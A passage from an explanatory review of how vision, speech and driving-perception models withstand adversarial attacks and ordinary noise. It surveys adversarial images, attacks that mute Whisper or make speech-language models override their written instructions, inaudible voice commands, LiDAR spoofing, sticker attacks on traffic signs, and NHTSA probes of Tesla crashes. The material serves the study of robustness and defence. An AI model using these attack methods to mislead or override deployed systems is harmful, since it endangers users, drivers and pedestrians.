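| Rank correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
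| Average effect of a larger model, other things equal | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |
| Comparisons in which the larger model did better | 25 of 26 | at most 10 of 26 | 12 of 26 |

The first two rows compare all 194 models, which differ in many ways at once. The last two compare models within groups that share the same family, training data, image resolution and patch size, and differ only in model size. In these groups, a larger model nearly always did better on ordinary photographs, but on the cars it did worse about as often as it did better. The average loss of 4.2 points on the cars therefore suggests that the effect of size is unpredictable, not that larger models generally do worse.

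Ordinary accuracy predicted these results poorly. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on their worst group of cars, where random guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%.

More training data was associated with better results on all three tests, and the choice of data also mattered. Models trained on one curated collection of about 2 billion examples averaged 78.7% on the cars, while those trained on an unfiltered collection of 2.5 billion averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to curation. That is probably too strong, because the averages cover different network designs and the makers of the curated collection had also enriched it in other ways. When model family, resolution and patch size were held fixed, models trained on larger and curated datasets still tended to do better. Zimmerli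 and colleagues also found that careful selection helped with visibly altered pictures.

The largest of the 194 models is small by current standards, and none of them can reason about a picture in words. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests 15 models that answer questions about pictures, using 124 misleading correlations. Even the best models often relied on these correlations. Further training on artificial examples helped with correlations the models had not seen before, but lowered their overall performance. A likely reason is that these shortcuts usually give the right answer. For example, cows do tend to stand in fields. Ilyas and colleagues make the same point about fragile patterns.

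### When the same changes mislead people

Researchers have also tested whether pictures designed to fool machines fool people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for less than a tenth of a second each, followed by a pattern that interrupted further visual processing. Participants had to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered some of the pictures to mislead a group of image classifiers, with a budget of 32/255, which is large enough to notice on a screen.

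People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. They were less affected when the researchers turned the same alteration upside down before adding it, so added noise alone does not explain the mistakes. In another condition, the picture showed neither of the two categories people could choose from, and they tended to choose the one the alteration was designed to suggest. Brief viewing leaves the brain little time for a second look, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who can study a picture at leisure.

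Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In one test, people saw two copies of the same photograph, for example of a vase of flowers. One copy had been altered so that a classifier would call it a cat, and the other so that the classifier would call it a truck. When asked which copy looked more like a cat, people picked the first more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 of 255 levels.

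That result shows that human vision is sensitive to some of the same patterns as classifiers, but not that people and machines are similarly vulnerable. Neither picture looked like a cat, and participants had to choose one anyway. The effect was a slight preference across many choices, whereas the same kind of change can make a classifier confidently give the wrong label.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found a much larger effect in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. They asked people to sort altered pictures into nine categories. Under the same limit on size, alterations computed on ordinary classifiers hardly affected people's answers, while those computed on adversarially trained classifiers often changed them, almost as much as they changed the answers of the adversarially trained networks themselves. These alterations could also steer people towards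 a category chosen in advance.

The budget limited the Euclidean length of the change to 30. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that equals shifting every value by about 20 of 255 levels. The attacker can also concentrate the change where it matters most, so the alterations are visible. But their size does not explain the result, because changes of the same size made using ordinary networks had little effect on people.

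A better explanation is that adversarial training stops a network from relying on many of the fragile patterns that people do not notice. An attacker then has to alter features that people also use, such as the outline of a head or the position of an eye, so that the picture starts to look like something else. Some of a robust model's remaining errors are therefore reasonable readings of the altered picture.

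This is the clearest evidence that machine vision can become more like human vision, and it came from adversarial training, not from scale alone. A change that misleads people as well as the machine is harder for an attacker to use unnoticed, and it is no longer a perceptual weakness in the sense used here. But what fools machines and what fools people overlap only partly, since people could recognise most of the attacked pictures that had fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best model.

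## Tests on speech and audio models

Researchers have studied audio attacks much less than visual ones. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, tabulated 65 studies, of which 58 involved images or video and only 9 audio. Existing results suggest that larger speech models usually cope better with ordinary noise, but deliberate attacks have worked on every size tested.

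A microphone turns changes in air pressure into an electrical signal, which a computer samples thousands of times a second. Whisper, a family of speech recognisers that OpenAI released in 2022, cuts the recording into 30-second pieces and converts each into a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. An encoder turns the chart into lists of numbers. A decoder then writes the text step by step, using those numbers and the words it has already written. Errors can enter at the microphone, if the hardware picks up something people cannot hear, or in the model, if the encoder represents the sound incorrectly or the decoder writes words the recording doesn't support. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that early versions of Whisper wrote plausible but almost always wrong names for the speakers, because many training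 transcripts included names.

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of wrong words, $D$ the number of missing words, $I$ the number of added words, and $N$ the number of words actually spoken. The rate can exceed 100% because a model can add any number of words.

### Noise and accents

Whisper is a useful test case because OpenAI trained models of several sizes on the same 680,000 hours of audio. The table shows word error rates that Radford and colleagues measured for the multilingual versions.

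| Model | Parameters | Audiobooks | Dinner parties | Interviews in African American English | Accented English (VoxPopuli) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 6.7% | 48.0% | 25.1% | 18.8% |
| Base | 74 million | 4.9% | 40.0% | 20.5% | 17.5% |
| Small | 244 million | 3.3% | 30.9% | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| Medium | 769 million | 2.7% | 27.6% | 14.9% | 19.1% |
| Large-v2 | 1.55 billion | 2.5% | 24.9% | 14.2% | 18.6% |

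Error rates on recordings of dinner parties and interviews fell by almost half from the smallest Whisper model to the largest. But on accented speech from VoxPopuli, a model 40 times as large as the smallest did no better. Unclear speech and faulty reference transcripts limit how low the error rate can go on any test, which might explain the lack of improvement on VoxPopuli. Large-v2 also trained for longer than the other models, so its small lead over Medium may not be due to its size.

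More training data also reduced errors, but with diminishing returns. The medium-sized Whisper model's average error rate on 12 English tests fell from 30.5% with about 3,400 hours of audio to 10.9% with 54,000 hours, but only to 9.9% with the full 680,000. English recognition may have been approaching human level by then. On 25 varied recordings, the error rate of professional transcribers working without software was only a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's.

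### Early attacks on Whisper

In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tested whether Whisper's robustness extends to deliberate attacks. They had full knowledge of the models and fed altered files straight into them. Audio researchers often state the perturbation budget as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the noise has as much energy as the speech, and every further 10 dB divides the noise's energy by ten. At 40 dB the noise has a ten-thousandth of the speech's energy, and people barely notice it.

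The first three columns of results are word error rates on 75 recordings. The last column shows how often the attacker could make the model write an exact sentence chosen beforehand.

| Model | Unaltered | Random noise at 0 dB | Attack noise at 40 dB | Chosen sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 14 of 17 |
| Base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 13 of 17 |
| Small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 9 of 17 |
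| Medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 11 of 17 |
| Large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 14 of 17 |

At every model size, attack noise did slightly more damage than random noise with 10,000 times its energy. Larger models resisted both kinds better, and by similar amounts, so the attack was no less efficient relative to random noise. The largest model still got about a third of the words wrong. Olivier and Raj used the same number of attack steps for every model, which may make the larger ones look more robust than they are.

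A larger and more varied training set apparently helped with random noise but not with attacks. The researchers ran the same tests on a recogniser trained only on LibriSpeech, about 1,000 hours of audiobooks, which is much smaller and less varied than Whisper's training set. Under attack, its error rate was 63.2%, close to the 61.5% for Whisper Small, which is similar in size. Under random noise, its error rate was 89.1%, against 52.0% for Whisper Small. This is thin evidence because it compares only one pair of models.

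Seventeen recordings are too few to show a trend in the chosen-sentence test, though attacks on Large did need noise with about ten times as much energy, on average, as attacks on Tiny. According to the paper, only attacks above 30 dB were counted, but the averages for Medium and Large are below 30 dB, so the attack success rates for those two models may be too high by the paper's own standard.

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, prepared a sound lasting less than a second for each of eight Whisper models. When they placed it before a recording, the model usually returned an empty transcript. Among the multilingual models, this worked on 99.6% of test recordings for Tiny, 99.5% for Base, 98.7% for Small and 97.8% for Medium. They did not test Large. The attack succeeded almost as often on Medium as on Tiny, but preparing the sound took about 19 times as much computation.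 When the sound had to be shorter or quieter, success fell further for the larger models, so how much protection size appears to give depends on the limits placed on the attacker.

The muting sounds did not transfer between models. A sound prepared for Tiny never muted Base, Small or Medium, and one prepared for Medium never muted the smaller models. Even sounds prepared on three or four models at once muted no more than two of them. The attack exploits an internal marker that ends the transcript. This marker corresponds to no real sound, so each model seems to represent it differently.

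Whisper's ability to handle many languages and to translate created two weaknesses that a recogniser limited to transcribing English would not have. Multilingual Whisper identifies the language before it transcribes, and Olivier and Raj found that misleading this step could push the error rate above 100% for languages with little training data, such as Armenian. Raina (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, used a short sound to make the model translate speech that it was supposed to transcribe.

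*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) compared many families of speech recognisers and found that larger models were generally more robust, while more training data had only a minor influence. Attacks tailored to each recording raised the error rate by 88.5 percentage points for Whisper Base, 56.6 for Medium and 53.6 for Large-v2. But when a single attack sound was used for all recordings, the increase grew with model size, from 2.7 points for Base to 3.7 for Medium and 6.2 for Large-v2.

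Accuracy on clean speech predicted robustness to ordinary disturbances much better than it predicted robustness to attack. Canary, which then led a public leaderboard for speech recognition, lost 61.7 points under the tailored attacks. Wav2Vec 2.0 Large, an older model that performed poorly on accented speech and in noisy gatherings, lost only 31.1. The attack may work better on some designs than others, so this doesn't establish that the older model is safer.

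### Newer recognisers

In the most recent broad test, *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) prepared a transfer attack on freely available speech encoders, including Whisper's, and then tried it on seven recognisers not used to prepare it. The table shows word error rates, and the first three columns of results come from a set of English recordings by one speaker.

| Recogniser | Clean | Random noise | Attack | Attack on Chinese speech |
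|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 3.5% | 3.7% | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 2.4% | 2.6% | 27.4% | 18.8% |
| FireRed-ASR | 2.0% | 2.9% | 33.5% | 19.3% |
| Fun-ASR | 1.9% | 2.5% | 43.7% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe | 2.2% | 6.7% | 46.1% | 60.1% |
| iFlytek | 3.6% | 3.8% | 49.6% | 19.2% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 2.2% | 2.7% | 63.6% | 144.6% |

The random noise was slightly stronger than the attack noise but did far less damage. These recognisers differ in design and training data as well as size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of scale. It does show that modern recognisers, including three closed commercial ones, can still be made to fail by an attacker who has no access to them.

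The attack noise was much louder than in the 2022 tests, at about 16 dB. Zhang and colleagues compare it to background noise in a café or on a street. Twenty listeners rated the sound quality at 3.0 out of 5 and the match between speech and text at 4.3. The listeners had the written text in front of them, which makes noisy speech easier to follow, so the test probably overstates how well people would understand the recordings alone.

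As with pictures, an older attack would have made GPT-4o-mini-transcribe look more robust. *E2E-VGuard* (2025), a method for protecting recordings against voice cloning, raised the model's error rate on the same English recordings to only 8.0%, although its noise was slightly louder.

The explanation also resembles the one for images. Zhang and colleagues split the attack into a part common to several encoders and a remainder. On 30 recordings, a recogniser built on the HuBERT encoder had an error rate of 155% with the common part alone and 26% with the remainder. This suggests that different encoders share some weaknesses, but HuBERT was one of the encoders used to prepare the attack, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar models.

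Cleaning up the sound afterwards helped only partly. On English recordings by several speakers, a denoising program lowered VibeVoice's error rate from 103.9% to 42.9%, and the best defence tested lowered it to 21.6%, compared with 1.4% for clean speech. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) had found that removing high-pitched sound could be an effective defence against attacks that suppress Whisper's output, but a similar filter left VibeVoice with an error rate of 71.1%.

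Zhang and colleagues paired several speech encoders with a small language model and tested them on recognising spoken commands. Their own encoder, trained on attacked speech, withstood attack better than StableToken, which was designed to withstand random noise. StableToken scored 96.7 on clean speech, 95.4 with random noise and 35.0 under attack, while their encoder scored 92.7, 89.3 and 77.9 in the same conditions. The test used the same kind of attack as the training, so their encoder may do less well against other kinds.

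### Models that take audio directly

Audio-language models take both sound and text as input and can answer questions about the sound. Zhang and colleagues' attack raised the word error rate of one such model, Qwen2-Audio, from 3.0% to 97.3% on English speech. Under the attack, Google's commercial model Gemini 3 Flash reached an error rate of 81.3% on Chinese speech. Having a capable language model after the audio encoder did not correct the transcription errors.

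The quality of answers to questions about audio declined less. Another AI model rated answers to 100 questions, and its average rating fell from 7.6 to 5.5 across four audio-language models and from 7.8 to 5.9 for Gemini 3 Flash. The decline may have been smaller because many questions can be answered without hearing every word.

*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) extended the earlier Whisper attacks to language models that take speech as input. More than 95% of the time, a single prepared sound silenced a model or made it perform a different task from the one in its written instructions.

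Models also fail without hidden noise. *When Audio and Text Disagree* (2025) found that models often followed misleading text over the audio. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of SALMONN identified vocal sounds correctly in 25.1% and 24.4% of such cases, so nearly doubling the size did not improve accuracy on this task. *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (Seth, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used leading questions and added speech about events that had not happened, and reports success rates of 95.35% on Audio Flamingo 3 and 79.65% on Gemini 3 Pro. These rates do not measure mishearing alone, because the models failed to check a suggestion against the sound, and some leading questions might mislead a person too.

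### From a file to a room

Most of these results come from altering a file and feeding it straight into the model. Attacks played in a room are harder because the loudspeaker, echoes and microphone change the sound before it reaches the model. Attacks on live speech are also harder because the attacker does not know which words will come next. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, partly overcame this by using a language model to predict the coming words. Their attack raised the error rate of Wav2Vec 2.0 from 2% to 35.6%, about three times the effect of the best earlier live method.

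Attacks can still work when played aloud, but *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) reports that those that do are typically audible to people. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) describes successful attacks on Qwen2-Audio after the audio was played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) tested eight audio-language models at distances of one to three metres and found that success varied between models and fell with distance. It is hard to say how much playback in a room usually weakens an attack without more tests of the same attack both as a file and through the air.

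### Commands that people cannot hear

An attacker can also target the microphone. *DolphinAttack* (2017) showed that some sounds outside the range of human hearing produce a signal in the microphone's circuits that a speech recogniser processes as a spoken command. The attack worked on 7 speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa, across 16 kinds of device. It started a video call on an iPhone, played music on an Amazon Echo and interfered with the navigation system of an Audi.

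This is sensor spoofing, like using sound to disturb a drone's motion sensors. A more accurate recogniser would not remove the weakness and might even transcribe a faint or distorted command better.

*Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023) reports that the attack worked from at most about 175 centimetres away in the 2017 tests. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes EarArray, a 2021 system that relies on inaudible commands fading faster than audible speech to detect the attack. It detected the commands with 99% accuracy and identified the direction they came from with nearly 98% accuracy. These figures do not show how many of the phones and speakers now in use would detect the attack.

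## Physical tests on cars and their sensors

A car may misread the road because a sensor records something false, the model misinterprets a good recording, or the rest of the driving system mishandles the model's output. Manufacturers improve these parts separately, often for reasons unrelated to security, and a larger model directly improves only the interpretation of what the sensors record. Researchers who test whole vehicles rarely know how large the models inside are. Their results therefore cannot isolate the effect of scale, but they do show how much of a vehicle's weakness lies outside the model.

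### False shapes and missing cars

A LiDAR is a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. If a reflection arrives after a time $t$, and $c$ is the speed of light, the object is at a distance of

$$r = \frac{ct}{2}$$

A lidar sensor measures distances in many directions, producing a cloud of points that a detection model uses to detect cars and people. Laser light from another source can spoof the sensor by creating points where nothing exists or moving the points that belong to a real object.

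Earlier researchers had tested such attacks almost entirely on one LiDAR from 2016, and assumed an attacker could arrange the false points in any shape. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption as part of a study of nine LiDARs, three older and six newer. On the 2016 unit, they produced recognisable false cars and people. The false car had enough points to pass for a real one, so the attack no longer depended on a flaw in the detector. A more capable detector would probably accept such a car too, unless data from another sensor contradicted it.

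But of the seven LiDARs on which the team measured this ability, only the 2016 unit let an attacker create chosen shapes. Newer LiDARs randomise the timing of their pulses or send them in a pattern that the sensor can recognise as its own (pulse fingerprinting). Either feature stops an attacker from predicting when a false reflection should arrive. By the formula above, a timing error of 10 billionths of a second moves a point by 1.5 metres. The random timing in five newer units caused typical errors of between 1.5 and 110 metres, which would scatter the points of a false car.

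Manufacturers added these features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with one another, and the security was a side effect. Another older unit had neither feature, but attackers still could not form shapes of their choice from false points. The unit fires two pulses at once, so the false points came in pairs at equal distances.

Making a real object disappear takes less precision, because the attacker only has to move its points somewhere else. This attack still worked on most of the newer units. In one outdoor demonstration, five real cars vanished from a detector's output for more than ten seconds. The unit with pulse fingerprinting largely resisted, losing about 2% of the points in the attacked area, compared with 78% for the 2016 unit. A newer unit without fingerprinting also lost very few points, but Sato and colleagues attribute that to the limits of their equipment.

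Newer LiDARs therefore removed one weakness but left another. The change came from the sensor's electronics, without any improvement in the model that processes the data.

### One detector, five training sets

An attack's success also depends on the detection model. Sato and colleagues simulated the attacks using errors they had measured on real LiDARs, and fed the results to five detection models of three types. They also compared versions of one model trained on five different driving datasets. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported any object overlapping the false car's intended position.

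| Training data | Success without random timing | Success with random timing, average of five LiDARs |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

The success rate ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the training data, with the same network design and sensors. The simulation covered only 15 distances, all within 14 metres, but the choice of distances is unlikely to explain differences this large.

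The versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes data could recognise a car from as few as ten points. This sensitivity helps them detect cars that are far away or partly hidden, but a few scattered false points may also be enough to make them detect a car that does not exist. A less sensitive detector ignores more false points, but an attacker can more easily make it miss a real object.

Pulse fingerprinting, which works in the sensor, has the same trade-off. At its current strength, it still lets through about 100 false readings. In the simulations, it reduced the success of attacks that create a false car by only 3% on average, because 100 points are often enough to look like a car. It reduced the success of attacks that hide a car by 63%, because a car that loses 100 points usually has enough left to be detected. A more complex fingerprint would help against both, but it would need more laser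 pulses, and eye safety limits how much light a LiDAR may emit.

### Vehicles in motion

These tests used stationary sensors, and a moving car is harder to target. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) had a human drive a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a pedestrian who stood safely beside the lane. The car travelled at up to 60 km/h on a private road, and the researchers recorded whether a detection model would have detected the pedestrian.

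They also developed an attack that overcame the fingerprinting that had largely defeated the previous one. Indoors, it removed at least 96% of the points in a limited field of view on two production LiDARs with fingerprinting. The table shows the results at 60 km/h for one LiDAR without fingerprinting and one with it. The "normally missed" columns give the share of readings in which the detector failed to find the pedestrian when there was no attack.

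| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting: normally missed | No fingerprinting: attack success | Fingerprinting: normally missed | Fingerprinting: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. On the LiDAR without fingerprinting, the pedestrian stayed hidden until the car barely had room to stop. The attack was no less effective at higher speeds.

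The result for the LiDAR with fingerprinting is harder to interpret. Sato and colleagues report that the attack's success rate fell to 50% at 20 to 30 metres because their equipment sometimes lost the sensor's signal. But the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time at that distance even without the attack, so the attack may have had no effect there. The detector used with this LiDAR was also much worse at finding a nearby pedestrian than the one used with the other LiDAR. The attack clearly worked at longer range, where the detector normally found the pedestrian every time.

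The researchers then tested a small vehicle driven by Autoware, a freely available self-driving program. It stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but hit the car when attacked. In another test, it stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The vehicle carried an older LiDAR on which the earlier study had found it impossible to create chosen shapes, but a wall is a much cruder shape than a car.

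These tests took place at 5 and 15 km/h. Sato and colleagues consider crashes at higher speeds "very likely to be feasible". This is a reasonable inference from the two sets of results, but nobody has shown a self-driving vehicle failing this way at road speed. They note that commercial robotaxis may have their own defences. They informed companies before publishing. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), a journal article by the same team, extends the work to detecting such attacks.

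Fingerprinting, like GPT-5.4, looked robust until someone developed a better attack. In the 2023 study, it was the best protection against attacks that make objects disappear. Two years later, it still made an attack harder but no longer prevented one.

### Altered signs and commercial cars

Cameras raise a different problem, because the sensor records an altered sign accurately but the model misreads it. Researchers have used printed stickers to hide traffic signs from research models since 2018, but had rarely tested such attacks on commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks on four popular cars from 2023 and 2024. They prepared these transfer attacks on two freely available models.

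Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, with one car doing both. Each of these five pairings of car and sign was tested against six versions of the attacks, making 30 combinations. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

| Attack published | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on commercial cars |
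|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Success on research models was also a poor predictor of which attack would work on a real car. The attack with the best published results never worked, while the one with the worst worked in every run of one combination.

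The low rate is unlikely to be the result of poor copies of the attacks. Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks because the original researchers had not released their code. On the original research models, the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals, or better.

Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. That car missed the stop sign in all three runs of each combination but read altered speed limit signs correctly.

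Each combination had only three runs, at 5 miles per hour in bright afternoon light. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one test out of eight, so some combinations with no successes may still be partly vulnerable. The attacks failed in all 84 runs across the other 28 combinations, which is much stronger evidence that they rarely work on these cars. Wang and colleagues estimate that their sample represents at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is probably too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, and the team tested only one model from each of four of them.

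### How a remembered sign protects a car

Part of the explanation may lie outside the recognition model. Wang and colleagues showed each car a normal sign for one to three seconds, then hid it for up to a minute while the car stood still. When the cars moved again, three of the four still responded as though the sign were there, and stopped only after passing its location. Object tracking, a common way of linking one video frame to the next, typically keeps a hidden object in memory for no more than three seconds.

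Someone who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could notice it. If $p_i$ is the chance that the sign stays hidden at moment $i$, and the $m$ moments are independent, the chance that the car never sees it is

$$P(\text{hidden throughout}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_m$$

Suppose a sticker hides a stop sign with probability 0.9, independently, at each of 20 moments as a car approaches. A researcher who averages over the moments would report a success rate of 90%. But the sign would stay hidden for all 20 moments in only $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of approaches. In the other 88%, the car would detect the sign at least once, which is enough for it to stop.

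For a false sign the same memory works against the car. If $q_i$ is the chance that the car believes in the false sign at moment $i$, then

$$P(\text{accepted at least once}) = 1 - (1-q_1)(1-q_2)\cdots(1-q_m)$$

If a car has a 10% chance of detecting a false sign as real at each of 20 moments, it has an 88% chance of doing so at least once. The car then keeps the false sign in memory until it has passed the sign's estimated location. Without this memory, the error would probably last a fraction of a second, and a driver might never notice it.

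Real moments are not independent. If a sticker works at one instant, it probably works a tenth of a second later, when the car is at nearly the same angle to it. If all 20 moments succeeded or failed together, the hidden sign would stay hidden 90% of the time and the false sign would succeed only 10% of the time. The true figures lie between these and the figures for independent moments.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to white-box tests on research models, measuring success separately at each distance. Memory cut the success rate from 56.8% to 6.6% for the 2018 attack, from 87.1% to 45.1% for the 2019 attack, and from 47.5% to 5.2% for the 2022 attack. The average for the 2022 attack can mislead because the attack hid the sign 89% of the time at less than 5 metres but only 3% of the time between 15 and 20 metres. An approaching car would almost certainly have seen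 the sign before the attack became effective.

The 2019 paper also included an attack that creates false signs. Averaged over distance, it did worse than the paper's attack for hiding signs. With memory included, it did better, at 87.6% against 45.1%. In transfer attacks, the figures were 64.2% for false signs and 12.4% for hidden ones. The team tested only hidden signs on real cars, so the greater danger of false signs was calculated, not observed.

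Memory cannot fully explain the commercial results, because the only car that was fooled has it and the attacks also failed on the one car without it. The cars' recognition models may differ too much from the ones used to prepare the attacks.

The slow speed of the tests may also have favoured the cars with memory. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign at 5 miles per hour, but less than 4 seconds at 30. If the car gets one independent chance per second to notice the sign, and the sign is hidden with probability 0.9 each time, it stays hidden throughout the approach about 10% of the time at 5 miles per hour and 66% at 30. Attacks that failed on the parking deck could therefore do better on a road, although speed would not help a sticker that never works at any distance.

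Remembering a sign takes no better vision and no larger model. It also gives no protection against signs that carry written commands.

### Several sensors at once

Most self-driving vehicles combine cameras with LiDAR, radar or both, a method called sensor fusion. The usual argument for its security is that an attacker must fool several sensors at once. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) makes this argument for fitting more than one LiDAR. The argument should be stronger for sensors of different kinds, because laser light that confuses a LiDAR does not affect radar. If an attacker has a 10% chance of fooling the camera and an independent 10% chance of fooling the LiDAR, the chance of fooling both is 1%.

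An attacker may need to fool one sensor or both, depending on what the car does when they disagree. Suppose an attack on each sensor has an independent 10% chance of success. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, hiding a real obstacle requires fooling both, which has a 1% chance. Creating a false obstacle requires fooling only one, which has a 19% chance. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, the chance of hiding a real one rises to 19% and the chance of creating a false one falls to 1%. Designers can combine the sensor readings in subtler ways, but they still have to decide how much to trust a single sensor that reports danger.

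The assumption that sensors fail independently can also be wrong. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed solid objects whose shape caused both the camera and the LiDAR model to miss them, so an attacker did not have to interfere with each sensor separately. They made such objects and recorded them with real sensors, but demonstrated the resulting collisions only in simulation.

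Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2022) report in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* that earlier LiDAR attacks failed against systems that also used a camera, as proponents of fusion would expect. But false LiDAR points consistent with the camera's image misled all eight perception systems they tested, including those with fusion, because the camera data did not contradict them.

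That result depends on an attacker's ability to place false points in a chosen pattern. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues later managed this on only one LiDAR, a 2016 unit, so the fusion study may overstate the danger to vehicles with newer ones. They also found that Hallyburton and colleagues had overestimated how inaccurate the false points would be, so the attack would probably be more effective on the 2016 unit than the fusion study suggests.

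Recent demonstrations often don't test sensor fusion. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world spoofing of a robot's LiDAR-based positioning over a long journey, but assumes the robot has no other sensors to check its position against. The Autoware vehicle that hit the inflatable car relied on LiDAR to detect objects. According to *SoK*, which traces how sensor errors spread through a self-driving system, several spoofing attacks can cause a collision only if LiDAR dominates the other sensors. An attack meant to hide an object must also continue without long gaps while the object is close and moving.

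Fusion therefore seems to make attacks considerably harder, though nobody outside the companies has measured how much harder on a commercial robotaxi. Makers also can't assume that a LiDAR is safe because it resists lasers. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) investigates manipulating a LiDAR's output with electromagnetic interference instead.

### Crashes in poor visibility

In mid-2021, Tesla began a large-scale switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone in cars driven on ordinary roads. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), still requires a human to supervise it. To make up for the limits of cameras, Tesla added software meant to detect when their view is poor and warn the driver.

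The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating the FSD software since October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either failed to detect that its view was impaired or gave no warning until just before impact. In several, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

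Glare blinds people too, so some of these errors may not be perceptual weaknesses in the strict sense. NHTSA is mainly concerned with the failure to notice the problem. A person dazzled by the sun usually knows it and can slow down, but the drivers in these cars may not have realised that the system's vision was impaired.

Tesla reported the fatal crash in June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began work on an update to the warning software the next day. The company concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also announced a new way of processing camera data that it says eliminates the effect of glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when the company had introduced it or which cars had it.

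NHTSA (2026) then opened an engineering analysis to examine how well the system detects poor visibility and whether it warns drivers in time. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and is required before the agency can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. In its July *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for the results of tests in fog, smoke and glare, and for everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers that document particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system, but it has not concluded that radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

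A count of nine crashes among millions of cars is not enough to calculate a crash rate. The distance driven with FSD, which was requested in the July letter, would help, but a fair comparison would also need the distance driven in poor visibility and the record of human drivers under the same conditions. The count may also be too low, because limits in Tesla's data prevented a uniform search for similar crashes.

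Two other investigations are less clearly about perception. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) concerns violations such as running red lights, which a car could commit even after detecting the light correctly. Lambert's *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (2026) reports that the agency began investigating openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance system, in September 2026, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11. An attentive driver can plainly see stopped vehicles in good conditions, but we can't tell from the number of crashes alone whether openpilot failed to detect them or failed to respond.

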